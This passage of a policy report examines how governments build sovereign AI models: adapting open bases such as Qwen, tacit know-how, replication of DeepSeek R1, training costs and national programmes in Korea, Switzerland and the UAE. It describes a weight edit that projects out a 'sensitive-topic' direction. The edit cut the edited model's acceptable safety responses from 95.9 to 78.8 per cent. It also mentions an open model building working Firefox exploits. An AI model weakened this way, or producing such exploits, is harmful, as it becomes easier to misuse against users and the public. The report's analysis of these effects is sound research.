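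Using more computation to answer each question can also substitute for further training. The team had the unmodified Qwen model write three answers to each question and then combine them into a fourth. Over four groups of tests, this scored 71.2, against 71.9 for a single answer from Thomson. It costs about four times as much per question, so a government that spent $150,000 a year on running the base model would spend an extra $450,000, the price of Thomson's final training run. Training would recover the full $40 million in one year only if the base model cost about $13 million a year to run, so extra answers are the better deal for a small administration.

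### Removing a base model's politics

Thomson Reuters' political neutrality test roughly measures the political discipline in a model's weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 31.3, Kimi K3 33.5 and Qwen3.5 51.5. But not all Chinese models score low, as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 91.0, above GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8.

The Imperial team's edit relies on the fact that a model's internal state looks different when it is about to answer a sensitive question. The team recorded that state, a long list of numbers, for many sensitive prompts and many neutral ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one, gives a direction v. An edit can then reduce the part of each weight grid's output that points along v:

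W′ = W − λ·v(vᵀW)

Here λ is the fraction to remove. The standard edit can damage other abilities, so the team spread the correction over the outputs that matter least for everything else. This version changed the model's other answers two to five times less than the standard edit. The team then briefly trained the model on ranked pairs, in which the better answer followed the Public AI Constitution, a published set of principles.

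Later reinforcement learning covered contested issues from more than 100 countries. On Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, for example, the model had to discuss the subject without refusing, taking a party's side or calling anyone "barbaric". Its neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 85.3 after the edit and to 97.3 by the end of training.

The edit and the ranked pairs cost about $1,100 at $5.12 an hour, but the edit had side effects. Chen and colleagues report that Snowdon refused unsafe requests only 0.8 percentage points less often than its base model. But on their larger safety suite of 11,167 prompts, the share of acceptable responses fell from 95.9 to 78.8 per cent, and Thomson's later training raised it only to 93.4 per cent.

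The robustness scores suggest the same problem. They average two tests, one of which checks whether a model will draft an argument from an overruled precedent because the user insists. Working back from the published average gives about 81 for Qwen, 33 for Snowdon and 63 for Thomson. An edit that makes a model less evasive about politics may also make it more willing to do what it should refuse, so a ministry that stopped after the cheap stage would have a model that was easier to misuse.

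Whether a model counts as neutral also depends on who writes the test. The original Qwen passed 97.8 per cent of the 450 political prompts in the safety suite, and Thomson passed 93.8 per cent. The same method can train a model towards any political position, so a government could spend about the same sum to make a model follow its official line and present it as sovereign.

Testing can only find the biases that testers think to look for. Chen and colleagues concede that later training may not undo some choices a developer makes in pretraining, though they doubt that developers have much reason to lock in harmless ones. Even a successful edit doesn't change where the model came from. Thomson Reuters' press release mentioned only "a strong open-source foundation", but its technology chief told a journalist that the base was Qwen, a Chinese model, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters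 built its own model on a Chinese open base*. If Washington asked allies to drop Chinese models, they would have to decide whether an edited version of one still counts as Chinese.

### Which bases governments choose

Governments have mostly chosen American base models. In data up to January 2026, Consensus Drift found 36 uses of a named base model across 23 national projects. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six, Qwen for five and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper for three. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Taiwan's TAIDE and Greece's Krikri are built on Llama, while Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM are built on Mistral's models. By mid-2026, according to CNAS, American models made up three-fifths of the foreign bases. Llama was still the most used, and Gemma was used as often as Mistral's models.

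The trend favoured Alibaba's Qwen models, which only Singapore's SEA-LION had used before 2025. One new project a quarter adopted them during 2025, including two in Thailand and one in the United Arab Emirates. Both countries are close partners of the United States. The Emirati project, K2 Think, is a reasoning model that the university MBZUAI and the technology company G42 released in September 2025. No new project chose Mistral after PLLuM in February 2025.

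These counts measure adoption, not how much the training improved the models. The clearest measured result in CNAS's survey is still Ticino's translator, which outperformed Llama Scout. That doesn't show that Apertus was the better base, because Llama Scout might have done as well with the same fine-tuning. Apertus is also fully open, which may be worth losing a few points of quality when the texts are confidential state papers.

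Ukraine chose Gemma for its national model and was still fine-tuning it in February 2026. Its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Ukraine is also assembling court documents, teaching material and wartime archives into public datasets that could be used for both retrieval and training. The institute recommends adapting open models over building national models from scratch, because those quickly fall behind the frontier. If Google stopped releasing Gemma models, Ukraine would keep its adaptation layer but have no newer Gemma to apply it to.

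### Does dependence on the base fade?

Chen and colleagues argue that each round of training can start from the previous round's model, and that after a few rounds it matters little who made the original. They haven't tested this. They plan to study whether the gains from successive rounds add up or the model drifts until its owner has to return to a fresh open model.

Thomson Reuters (2026) says that it has changed the model that Thomson is built on many times over the past several years and will keep doing so as open models improve.

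The merging method also works against the claim. If Δ is the change that each round of continued training makes, the weights after n rounds are

base + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … + αₙΔₙ

However many stages of further training a model goes through, its weights are still the original weights plus the changes from each stage. A team that preserves the model's old skills is therefore preserving the original developer's work. At 200 billion tokens a round, a team would need 50 rounds to match the ten trillion tokens on which the Korean team pretrained A.X K1. Further training also normally leaves the model's architecture unchanged, so the original developer's design still determines which chips can run it well.

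A strong new base model can also match one adapted through further training. Kimi K3, with no further training, scored 77.6 on the 23 categories other than political neutrality, and Thomson scored 77.7. K3 has seven times as many weights and costs more to run, and Thomson is better at law. But K3 is better at tax, journalism and especially coding, and anyone could download it a month before Thomson appeared.

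If no new base appeared for a year or two, the effect would depend on the task. Ticino's translator would work as well as before. A specialist model could keep improving, since Thomson Reuters says it has used less than a tenth of its content so far. General ability would be harder to improve, because Thomson's gain there was probably about one point. The closed frontier has recently gained one to 2.4 points a month on Epoch AI's index, so a year without a new base could leave an adapted model 12 to 29 points further behind. More reinforcement learning would recover some of this, and Chen and colleagues expect it to bring much of their future progress, but nobody has shown how far a team their size could take it on a fixed base.

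A pause of that length is possible, though open releases continued into December 2026. Alibaba moved to hold back its best model, and Consensus Drift notes that Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form. Projects that rely on Llama are the most exposed to a pause.

The best preparation is to keep the cleaned text, the ranked answers, the tests and the engineers' code, which can all be reused with another base model. Reusing them takes some effort. The Thomson team chose the best mixture of training data on its small model, but on the large model that mixture did worse than one picked by hand, and the team had to search again. A country can also save several families of weights while they are available, including Apertus, whose training another laboratory could continue.

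## Skilled people and know-how

A country that has saved a model's weights and training text still needs people who can train the next model. Some of their knowledge is in published papers and code. The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people pass on through practice and personal contact but never fully write down. If building a strong model depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a country could download every open model and still be unable to make a successor. Sociologists, economists and military analysts have studied the same problem in lasers, nuclear weapons, company laboratories and fighter jets.

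### Lasers and bombs

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser, whose parts cost only £500 to £2,000. The sociologist Harry Collins then traced how seven British laboratories tried to build their own. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Of the twelve links he mapped between laboratories, four involved people moving for a long period.

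The articles left out details that their writers did not know were important. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Experts could also pass on unnecessary requirements. One laboratory sent out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British team found this impossible, while another filed the shapes roughly by hand and an American one used aluminium banister rail.

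Rivalry between laboratories also limited what scientists shared. One told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The most helpful British laboratory was a government one that was too far ahead to fear competition from the universities. In a 1985 book quoted in the online profile *Collins*, Collins wrote that nobody succeeded by learning from a "middle man" who had not built the laser himself. His findings imply that an AI team with only the weights and the technical report will get stuck and will need contact with people who have trained such a model.

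*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes a similar case about the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union chose to copy the American design, using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked on the American project, because a 1946 American law ended the collaboration and the British team had left its written records behind. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, British planners in 1944 expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

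These figures exaggerate the part played by know-how, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium, and the British programme had to fight other government bodies for skilled staff. MacKenzie also notes that the first test of every overseas programme seems to have worked, which suggests that outsiders can recreate the skill if they have enough time and people. On this evidence, a country copying an AI model should expect to repeat much of the original work and to underestimate the team it needs. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that the skill disappears if nobody uses it. When they interviewed American weapons designers, only a few dozen fully experienced ones were left, they write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

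### Why hiring experts may not be enough

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that an organisation's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it, which they call absorptive capacity, depends mostly on what the organisation already knows. Students who had learned the programming language Pascal, for example, picked up a second language much more effectively than beginners. A company's own research therefore produces new results and also makes the company better at using other people's.

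Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a company can quickly buy the ability to use outside knowledge by hiring staff, paying consultants or taking over another firm. New experts don't know the organisation's routines and problems, and their colleagues may not know enough to work with them. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, because it can no longer tell which developments are important. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". Applied to AI, their theory predicts that published recipes mainly help those who already train models. A ministry that hires a few famous researchers but has no engineers for them to work with will get little for its money.

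Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) that weapons have become so complex that they are harder to copy than they were a century ago, despite globalisation and computer espionage. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli says that China, for example, had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests and its engineers couldn't work out why. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors on tacit knowledge: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

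If AI resembles jet engines, followers should fall further behind as models become more complex, even if they steal the files. Many political scientists told the Gillis that a country with enough political will can copy anything. The Gillis reply that experience takes a long time to build, even for a determined government.

### What technical reports disclose

Developers differ widely in how much they disclose in their reports. OpenAI's report on its GPT-4o model gave no details of the model's size, training procedure or data, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). DeepSeek's reports are much fuller and include ablation studies. In these studies, researchers remove one component of a model and measure how much worse it gets, which shows readers which ideas helped. The report on R1 also describes two methods that DeepSeek tried and dropped.

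As with Kimi K3, the main gap is the data. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) reports that DeepSeek kept private the make-up of its pretraining data, its fine-tuning code, and the details of how it used human feedback. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adds that DeepSeek probably filtered R1's training examples heavily and corrected some afterwards. The model's humanlike reasoning may therefore depend a good deal on choices that outsiders can't see.

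A Canadian scientist told Collins that a laser article always contained enough to prove the result but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". DeepSeek published much more than that and released the weights, so other laboratories could check their own work against a finished model.

### How close the copies of R1 came

The best-known attempt to reproduce R1 began within days of its release in January 2025. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) set out to rebuild the missing data and code in three steps: reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, repeat the reinforcement learning, and then run the whole process from a base model to a finished one. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* reports that after a week the team could reproduce DeepSeek's published scores on a mathematics test, which showed that it was running the downloaded model correctly.

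By 26 May the team had collected 350,000 checked solutions from R1 and used them to train a model with seven billion weights, which performed as well as DeepSeek's own model of that size. This completed the project's first step. More than a year later, a commenter on the Hacker News thread *Open Reproduction of DeepSeek-R1* pointed out that the project had never got beyond it.

The table shows how far DeepSeek's small models were from R1, using scores that Epoch AI compiled. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA is the graduate science test.

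| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The seven-billion-parameter model scores almost as well as R1 on MATH but more than 20 points lower on the other two tests. Hugging Face had reproduced a way of teaching R1's ability to a smaller model, but not the way DeepSeek made R1. That doesn't prove that the published recipe was inadequate, since Hugging Face's team may have run short of chips or lost interest as better open models came out.

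Other groups repeated the reinforcement learning on a smaller scale. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replication work, lists DeepCoder, a programming model with 14 billion weights that its developers say matches OpenAI's o3-mini. It also lists studies that questioned parts of DeepSeek's account, including whether such training produces sudden moments of insight. None of these groups needed a former DeepSeek employee, so Collins's prediction fails for small models. AI researchers can run a small experiment in hours and compare the score with a published one, whereas the laser builders had no way of finding out why their machine didn't work.

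Companies and academics have copied whole breakthroughs with even less information. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained o1, but several companies, including DeepSeek, had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to build one. Ho also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Academics who knew only the outline of its design built a rival within seven months, using roughly half the computing power. The rival scored 80.3 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2.

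None of these cases resembles the bomb, which took longer to copy than to invent. However, the groups that copied quickly already had teams that had built similar systems, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect. A group of Chinese companies that started building large models only after DeepSeek's success may be an exception. Many of them got near the best open models in about six months, according to a comment by the researcher Nathan Lambert that Willison (2025) reposted. But those companies were not working alone. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, describes Chinese laboratories that deliberately share ideas and build on one another's models, and writes that researchers in Silicon Valley swap technical secrets with friends after work. Both habits resemble the visits and phone calls that Collins recorded.

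The Gillis' prediction of a widening gap has mixed support. Cloutier and colleagues instead describe cycles in which one laboratory jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. The lag shrank until R1's release and then grew again, on both public and private tests.

### Can talent make up for fewer chips?

Ho asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by being cleverer. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Ho considers three ways to close such a gap.

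The poorer companies could invent better methods. They have strong researchers, and having fewer chips pushes them towards efficient designs. But they need chips to test their ideas, and some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. Ho thinks the richer companies probably invent faster, since modern language models and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI.

Copying inventions is cheaper than making them, but even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would keep working in the meantime. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially when the followers publish their weights. One economic study that Ho cites found that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. That benefit is much too small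 to offset a tenfold gap in compute. If copying were enough, MiniMax and Zhipu would not need to use so much of their compute for experiments.

Ho finds distillation the most promising of the three. About four billion tokens of R1's output were enough to train the small models distilled from it, and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Claude. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes compute go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denies R1's success depended on rivals' outputs. Lambert expects distillation to become less useful because models now learn more from their own trial and error in reinforcement learning. He also notes that few recipes for frontier-quality post-training have been published, so post-training may still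 depend on know-how that companies keep private.

Know-how depends partly on access to chips, because people learn to train large models by running experiments on large machines and seeing how those machines fail. A European developer with one of the EU's planned gigafactories to itself would probably still be compute-poor in Ho's sense, but its staff would get that practice.

### Team sizes and pay

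Building a strong model takes surprisingly few people. DeepSeek's paper on R1 credits about 200, and the team that built the Thomson model from Qwen had at most three dozen engineers and scientists. Those figures leave out the many people who prepared data or ran the data centres. The British bomb planners' mistake shows the danger of basing a staffing plan on such figures.

Ho estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000, and Ho estimates that their American counterparts earn about twice as much even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Leading senior researchers earn far more, and American companies often hire them away from one another.

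At $350,000 each, 200 people would cost $70 million a year. Running 100,000 B200 chips costs about $1.5 billion a year at the $1.70 an hour each that a very large cloud company pays. A government that could afford the chips could easily match junior American salaries, unless its civil service pay rules forbade it. Persuading people to come is harder. Ho writes that most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, and the United States is still where many of them most want to work. A researcher who moves to a smaller country would give up colleagues and computing power as well as pay. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most states can't control where skilled people work.

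### How know-how reaches allies

Of the ways to transfer know-how, hiring people who have already done the work has the best evidence. It accounts for a third of the links in Collins's study, and it helped to create France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory in Paris, and Ho mentions researchers who later moved there from OpenAI. But people also move the other way, especially from universities to companies with more chips. A country that funds scholarships to California may therefore lose the people it wanted to train.

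Mistral is also the best argument for hosting foreign offices of American companies. Meta's Paris laboratory did its own research and gave local people experience with large models that they could take elsewhere. Staff learn much less at a sales office or one that only adapts products to the local market. Even researchers at a foreign office miss conversations in Silicon Valley, and the company decides which projects they may see. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States. A broader rule of that kind could deny an ally's citizens access to the newest models even if they worked in an American laboratory.

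Joint projects with universities have produced results in post-training. Imperial College London removed most of the political slant from Thomson's base model, and a university in the Emirates helped to build K2 Think on top of Qwen. Both projects started from somebody else's finished model, so they are evidence that universities can teach adaptation, but they are little evidence of whether the same arrangement would teach pretraining at scale.

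Exchanges between safety institutes teach people how to test models. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 together in July, and their staff had to agree on tasks, settings and how to interpret the results. These skills are useful to any country that has to decide which models to trust. Woodward and Rogoyski add that an organisation can practise containing AI systems on its own machines without owning a frontier model. But the institutes don't train frontier models, so their staff can't teach an ally to build one.

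A partner who isn't a competitor is likely to share more, as the government laboratory in Collins's study did. The teams behind Apertus and Olmo, a family of fully open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, publish their data and code and have little reason to hide the rest. Ho notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. An ally would learn more by sending engineers to work on such a project for a year than by signing a research agreement with a leading closed laboratory, even though the resulting model would be weaker.

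### Buying expertise from AI agents

A country may soon be able to rent some of this expertise instead of training or recruiting people. AI agents can already write training code, run experiments and look for the causes of failures. Open models can do some work that used to require rare specialists. In an October 2026 test by Epoch AI, the open-weight GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. If agents can also do the specialist work of training models, a small country's shortage of experts would become mostly a shortage of money and chips.

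The usual reply is that the best agents are closed. A foreign supplier can withdraw them, and their developers can run more copies of them than anyone else. Ho warned in April that this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same, although he then thought the effect was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". The effect is probably larger now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. If closed agents doubled the speed of a laboratory's research and open agents raised it by half, the leader would do 24 months' worth of work in a year and the follower 18. The follower would then fall behind by six months' worth of work each year, even with the same staff and chips.

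This matters less to a country that only wants to be able to build a good model of its own. It can save an open agent along with the other weights and will still have it after its experts retire or take jobs abroad. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that unwritten skills are lost when the people who have them die, but a saved agent would preserve at least some of those skills.

An open agent may still be a middle man in Collins's sense. It has learned from published papers and code, but may lack the training tricks that closed laboratories never published. Unlike a human go-between, it can run its own experiments if it has the chips. Somebody also has to judge the results. American weapons designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs didn't replace human judgement. Agents are far more capable than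 those programs, but a government without engineers who train models, even small ones, can't tell whether an agent has done the job well.

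## Training a model from scratch, alone or with other allies

A government with capable engineers can train a model from scratch instead of adapting another developer's. It starts with random weights and runs every stage of training domestically. This is the only way to get a successor model without waiting for another developer's next release, and the cost depends mostly on how recent a model the country wants to match.

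### Where the money goes

Company accounts are the best evidence of what a model developer spends. Epoch AI broke down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese firms, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the other two.

| Cost | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
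| Compute for serving users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $2.9 billion, including other costs | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other | (in the line above) | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Research compute is the largest item at all three, at 42 to 59 per cent of the total. Final training runs are the smaller part of it. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

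Electricity is a small part of the cost of developing a model. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI put hardware at 47 to 67 per cent of development cost, staff at 29 to 49 per cent and energy at 2 to 6 per cent. European industry pays roughly twice the American price for power, which on those shares would add only a few per cent to the cost of a model. Connecting a large site to the grid is harder than paying for its power, and can take years. Outsiders know least about the cost of data. South Korea's next model project sets aside 800 billion won for data, about 17 per cent of the government's contribution, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026).

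Spending has risen steeply since 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twenty times what the company paid in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Customers pay for much of this spending. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, though it still made an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A new national laboratory would have no customers to help cover such costs.

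### Why last year's model is cheap

The cost of a leading training run keeps rising because developers add computing power faster than chips get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the chip performance a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Training costs therefore rise about 3.5-fold a year. Growth in the cost of the most expensive run seems to have slowed. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, that cost has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4 in 2023, rising about tenfold in total to hundreds of millions of dollars.

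*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) starts higher, at about $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026, and projects $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. Both projections assume compute grows 2.5-fold a year, half of Epoch's long-run rate.

At the same time, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls as better methods save compute. The older estimate, a halving every eight months, is a saving of about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. It found a median saving of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold, but its 80 per cent interval for the following year runs from 2-fold to 200-fold. The price of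 running a model to reach a given benchmark score also falls five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

The two trends combine into a rough formula for what it costs today to match a model that led the world t years ago:

cost = F ÷ (g × r)^t

If a leading training run costs $1.5 billion now, that cost doubles each year, and the cost of reaching a fixed capability level falls by a factor of 4.5 each year, then matching a one-year-old model costs about $170 million and matching a two-year-old one about $19 million. The factor of 4.5 combines the older threefold saving with cheaper chips. With MIRI's median instead, matching the one-year-old model would cost about $31 million.

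These figures cover only the final training runs. If experiments raise the total to four to ten times as much, as the accounts of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest, last year's model costs between $0.7 billion and $1.7 billion at the slower rate of saving. Many states could afford that. On the same assumptions, matching the current frontier would cost $7 billion to $16 billion, and about twice as much a year later. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state "can always build last year's model". But being a year behind now means a larger capability gap than it used to, because the closed frontier has recently moved about twice as fast as its long-run trend of 14 points a year on Epoch's index.

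### What governments have built

By mid-2026 CNAS had counted 184 projects from 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. Four-fifths of the projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026 were data centres or schemes to share computing power. Forty per cent of the countries in the index back only one project.

The number of models that governments have had trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, and these models now make up about 40 per cent of all model projects. CNAS attributes the growth to fear of losing access to foreign suppliers. Most of the models are small, with about two-thirds under 70 billion weights, but they add to what everyone else can download. In January 2026, Consensus Drift found that 43 of 50 national model projects, including those built on foreign base models, had published their weights or promised to.

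Five programmes show the range.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training chips | Money | Standing at release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, United Arab Emirates | September 2023 | 180 billion | Up to 4,096 A100s | State research institute, budget unpublished | Top of the open models, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Mainly research and downloads |
| Apertus, Switzerland | September 2025 | 70 billion | Up to 4,096 GH200s | About CHF 20 million, plus time on a public supercomputer | Near Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 | Translation in Ticino |
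| Mistral Large 3, France | December 2025 | 675 billion | 3,000 H200s | Private, with €1.7 billion raised that September | Sixth among open models in user votes on the LMArena website | Sold to businesses and governments |
| Sarvam 105B, India | February 2026 | 105 billion | 4,096 H100s | About 1 billion rupees ($11 million) of subsidised computing | Its developer compared it with DeepSeek R1, then a year old | Health and education |
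| Motif 3, A.X K2 and K-EXAONE, South Korea | August 2026 | 314 to 750 billion | 1,024 to 1,536 H200s for the earlier A.X K1 | 200 billion won ($136 million) of planned state support for five teams | 31 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, where the best closed model had 63 | Web portals, trials in defence |

All five trained on 1,000 to 4,000 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 chips, with a capital cost of $3 billion to $5 billion, as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026. With a few per cent of that many chips, a team can finish one good run but can't test many ideas beforehand.

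The Emirates' experience shows how quickly a country can lose a strong position. Falcon 180B was the leading open model for a time in 2023, yet two years later the country's best-known new model, K2 Think, was built on Alibaba's Qwen. The university behind K2 Think then trained its own base model, with 70 billion weights, and built the next version on that. The country was not short of money. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that it has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, mostly into infrastructure that still relies on American chips and is exposed to American law.

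Mistral is the only one of the five that has to support itself with revenue from customers, and its models have spread most widely. Several European governments have built on them, and Morocco is working with the company on models in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh. Consensus Drift calls Mistral the closest thing to a leading open-weight laboratory outside the two producer states. But Mistral is a private company, and its owners or licences can change, so a French ministry that relies on it depends more on French law and commercial contracts than on state control.

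India and Switzerland had a different goal. Sarvam trained its models heavily on Indian languages, and Woodward and Rogoyski judge that India defines sovereignty by usefulness at home rather than parity with the frontier. Models a year behind the frontier may be enough for that purpose. The clearest evidence comes from the Swiss model Apertus, in the canton of Ticino.

### What counts as from scratch

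South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition in June 2025 to develop models that reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best. Five consortia presented their first models that December (The Korea Times, 2025), and within days critics questioned how Korean the models were.

The head of Sionic AI, a Korean start-up, accused the company Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu, because some of the two models' weights looked alike. Upstage invited outside experts to inspect its saved checkpoints and training logs, and the head of Sionic AI apologised. Checkpoints are good evidence because a developer that copied a finished model would have no record of its weights changing from random numbers to their final values.

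Naver Cloud was in a weaker position because it acknowledged that the image-processing part of its model used weights from a Qwen component. Naver argued that the core language model was its own and that reusing a standard component was sensible engineering. In January the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Naver had failed the independence test, as the ministry allowed teams to borrow published designs and code but required them to initialise and train their own weights.

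Naver's choice passes the withdrawal test, because Alibaba can't take the component back and the model would still read images if Alibaba disappeared. But Naver had not practised training that component, so it would be less prepared to build the next one. The ministry's rule makes sense if the competition aims to produce a team that can build successors, but less sense if it aims to give Korean users the best available service, because every borrowed part would free chips for training the rest of the model. The rule also allows other kinds of dependence. Teams can use foreign chips, and they can train a model from random weights on text that a foreign model generated.

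### South Korea's two tracks

The August 2026 round exposed a conflict between benchmark performance and usability. Motif Technologies, a small company that had joined after the January eliminations, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG AI Research with 31. The ministry dropped Motif and kept the other three. Kim (2026) explains in *Top AAII Motif Eliminated* that the index counted for 25 of the 100 points, so Motif's lead over LG was worth only four points. Experts and users awarded 60 points, and officials said Motif had done worse on usability.

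Some critics suspected teams of tuning their models to the public tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to Ahn's Korean-language report on the August evaluation (2026).

None of the models came near the 95 per cent target, which Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) put at a score above 57. But among the winning teams, SK Telecom was supplying A.X K1 for defence applications, and Upstage had connected its model to Korean web portals and ran it on chips from the Korean designer FuriosaAI. Running a model on domestic chips matters for the withdrawal test, although it is much easier than training one on them.

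Each surviving team received 1,000 chips for the rest of the year. Officials valued this support at 40 billion won, or roughly $30 million, based on six months' rent. That is between $6 and $7 per chip-hour, nearly four times the $1.70 that a very large cloud company pays to own and run a B200. Over six months, the chips provide about 4.4 million chip-hours, enough to repeat A.X K1's pretraining run once or twice.

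The ministry concluded that spreading chips among rivals would not close the gap. In October it announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public equity, which private investors must match. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. That is about $290,000 a chip, six to ten times what Woodward and Rogoyski's figures imply for a chip in a large cluster, so the budget probably also covers buildings, networks and running costs. The competition continues alongside the new project. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the ministry will pick two finalists in February 2027 and start the frontier project in March.

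The ambition has also changed. In an interview reported in Korean by Ahn (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies. Ryu thinks that about 5 trillion won of public money and an equal amount from investors could produce a model close to China's best open ones, and that such a model would solve a great many problems. The government had not yet decided who would lead the project or whether to admit foreign investors.

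### What joint projects have delivered

Countries that can't afford to train a frontier model alone can share the cost, and several groups of countries have tried this on a small scale. EuroLLM, a research partnership across several European countries, used a European public supercomputer in Barcelona to train models that cover all 24 official EU languages. It published a model with nine billion weights in December 2024 and later one with 22 billion. These models are usable for translation and other language tasks but are far from the frontier.

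OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres and a budget of €37.4 million. Its early releases were small reference models, one for each of several dozen languages, which researchers use to compare training data. In Latin America, a Chilean centre coordinates Latam-GPT, working with partners across the region to collect regional data and train on it. The model starts from Meta's Llama rather than from scratch.

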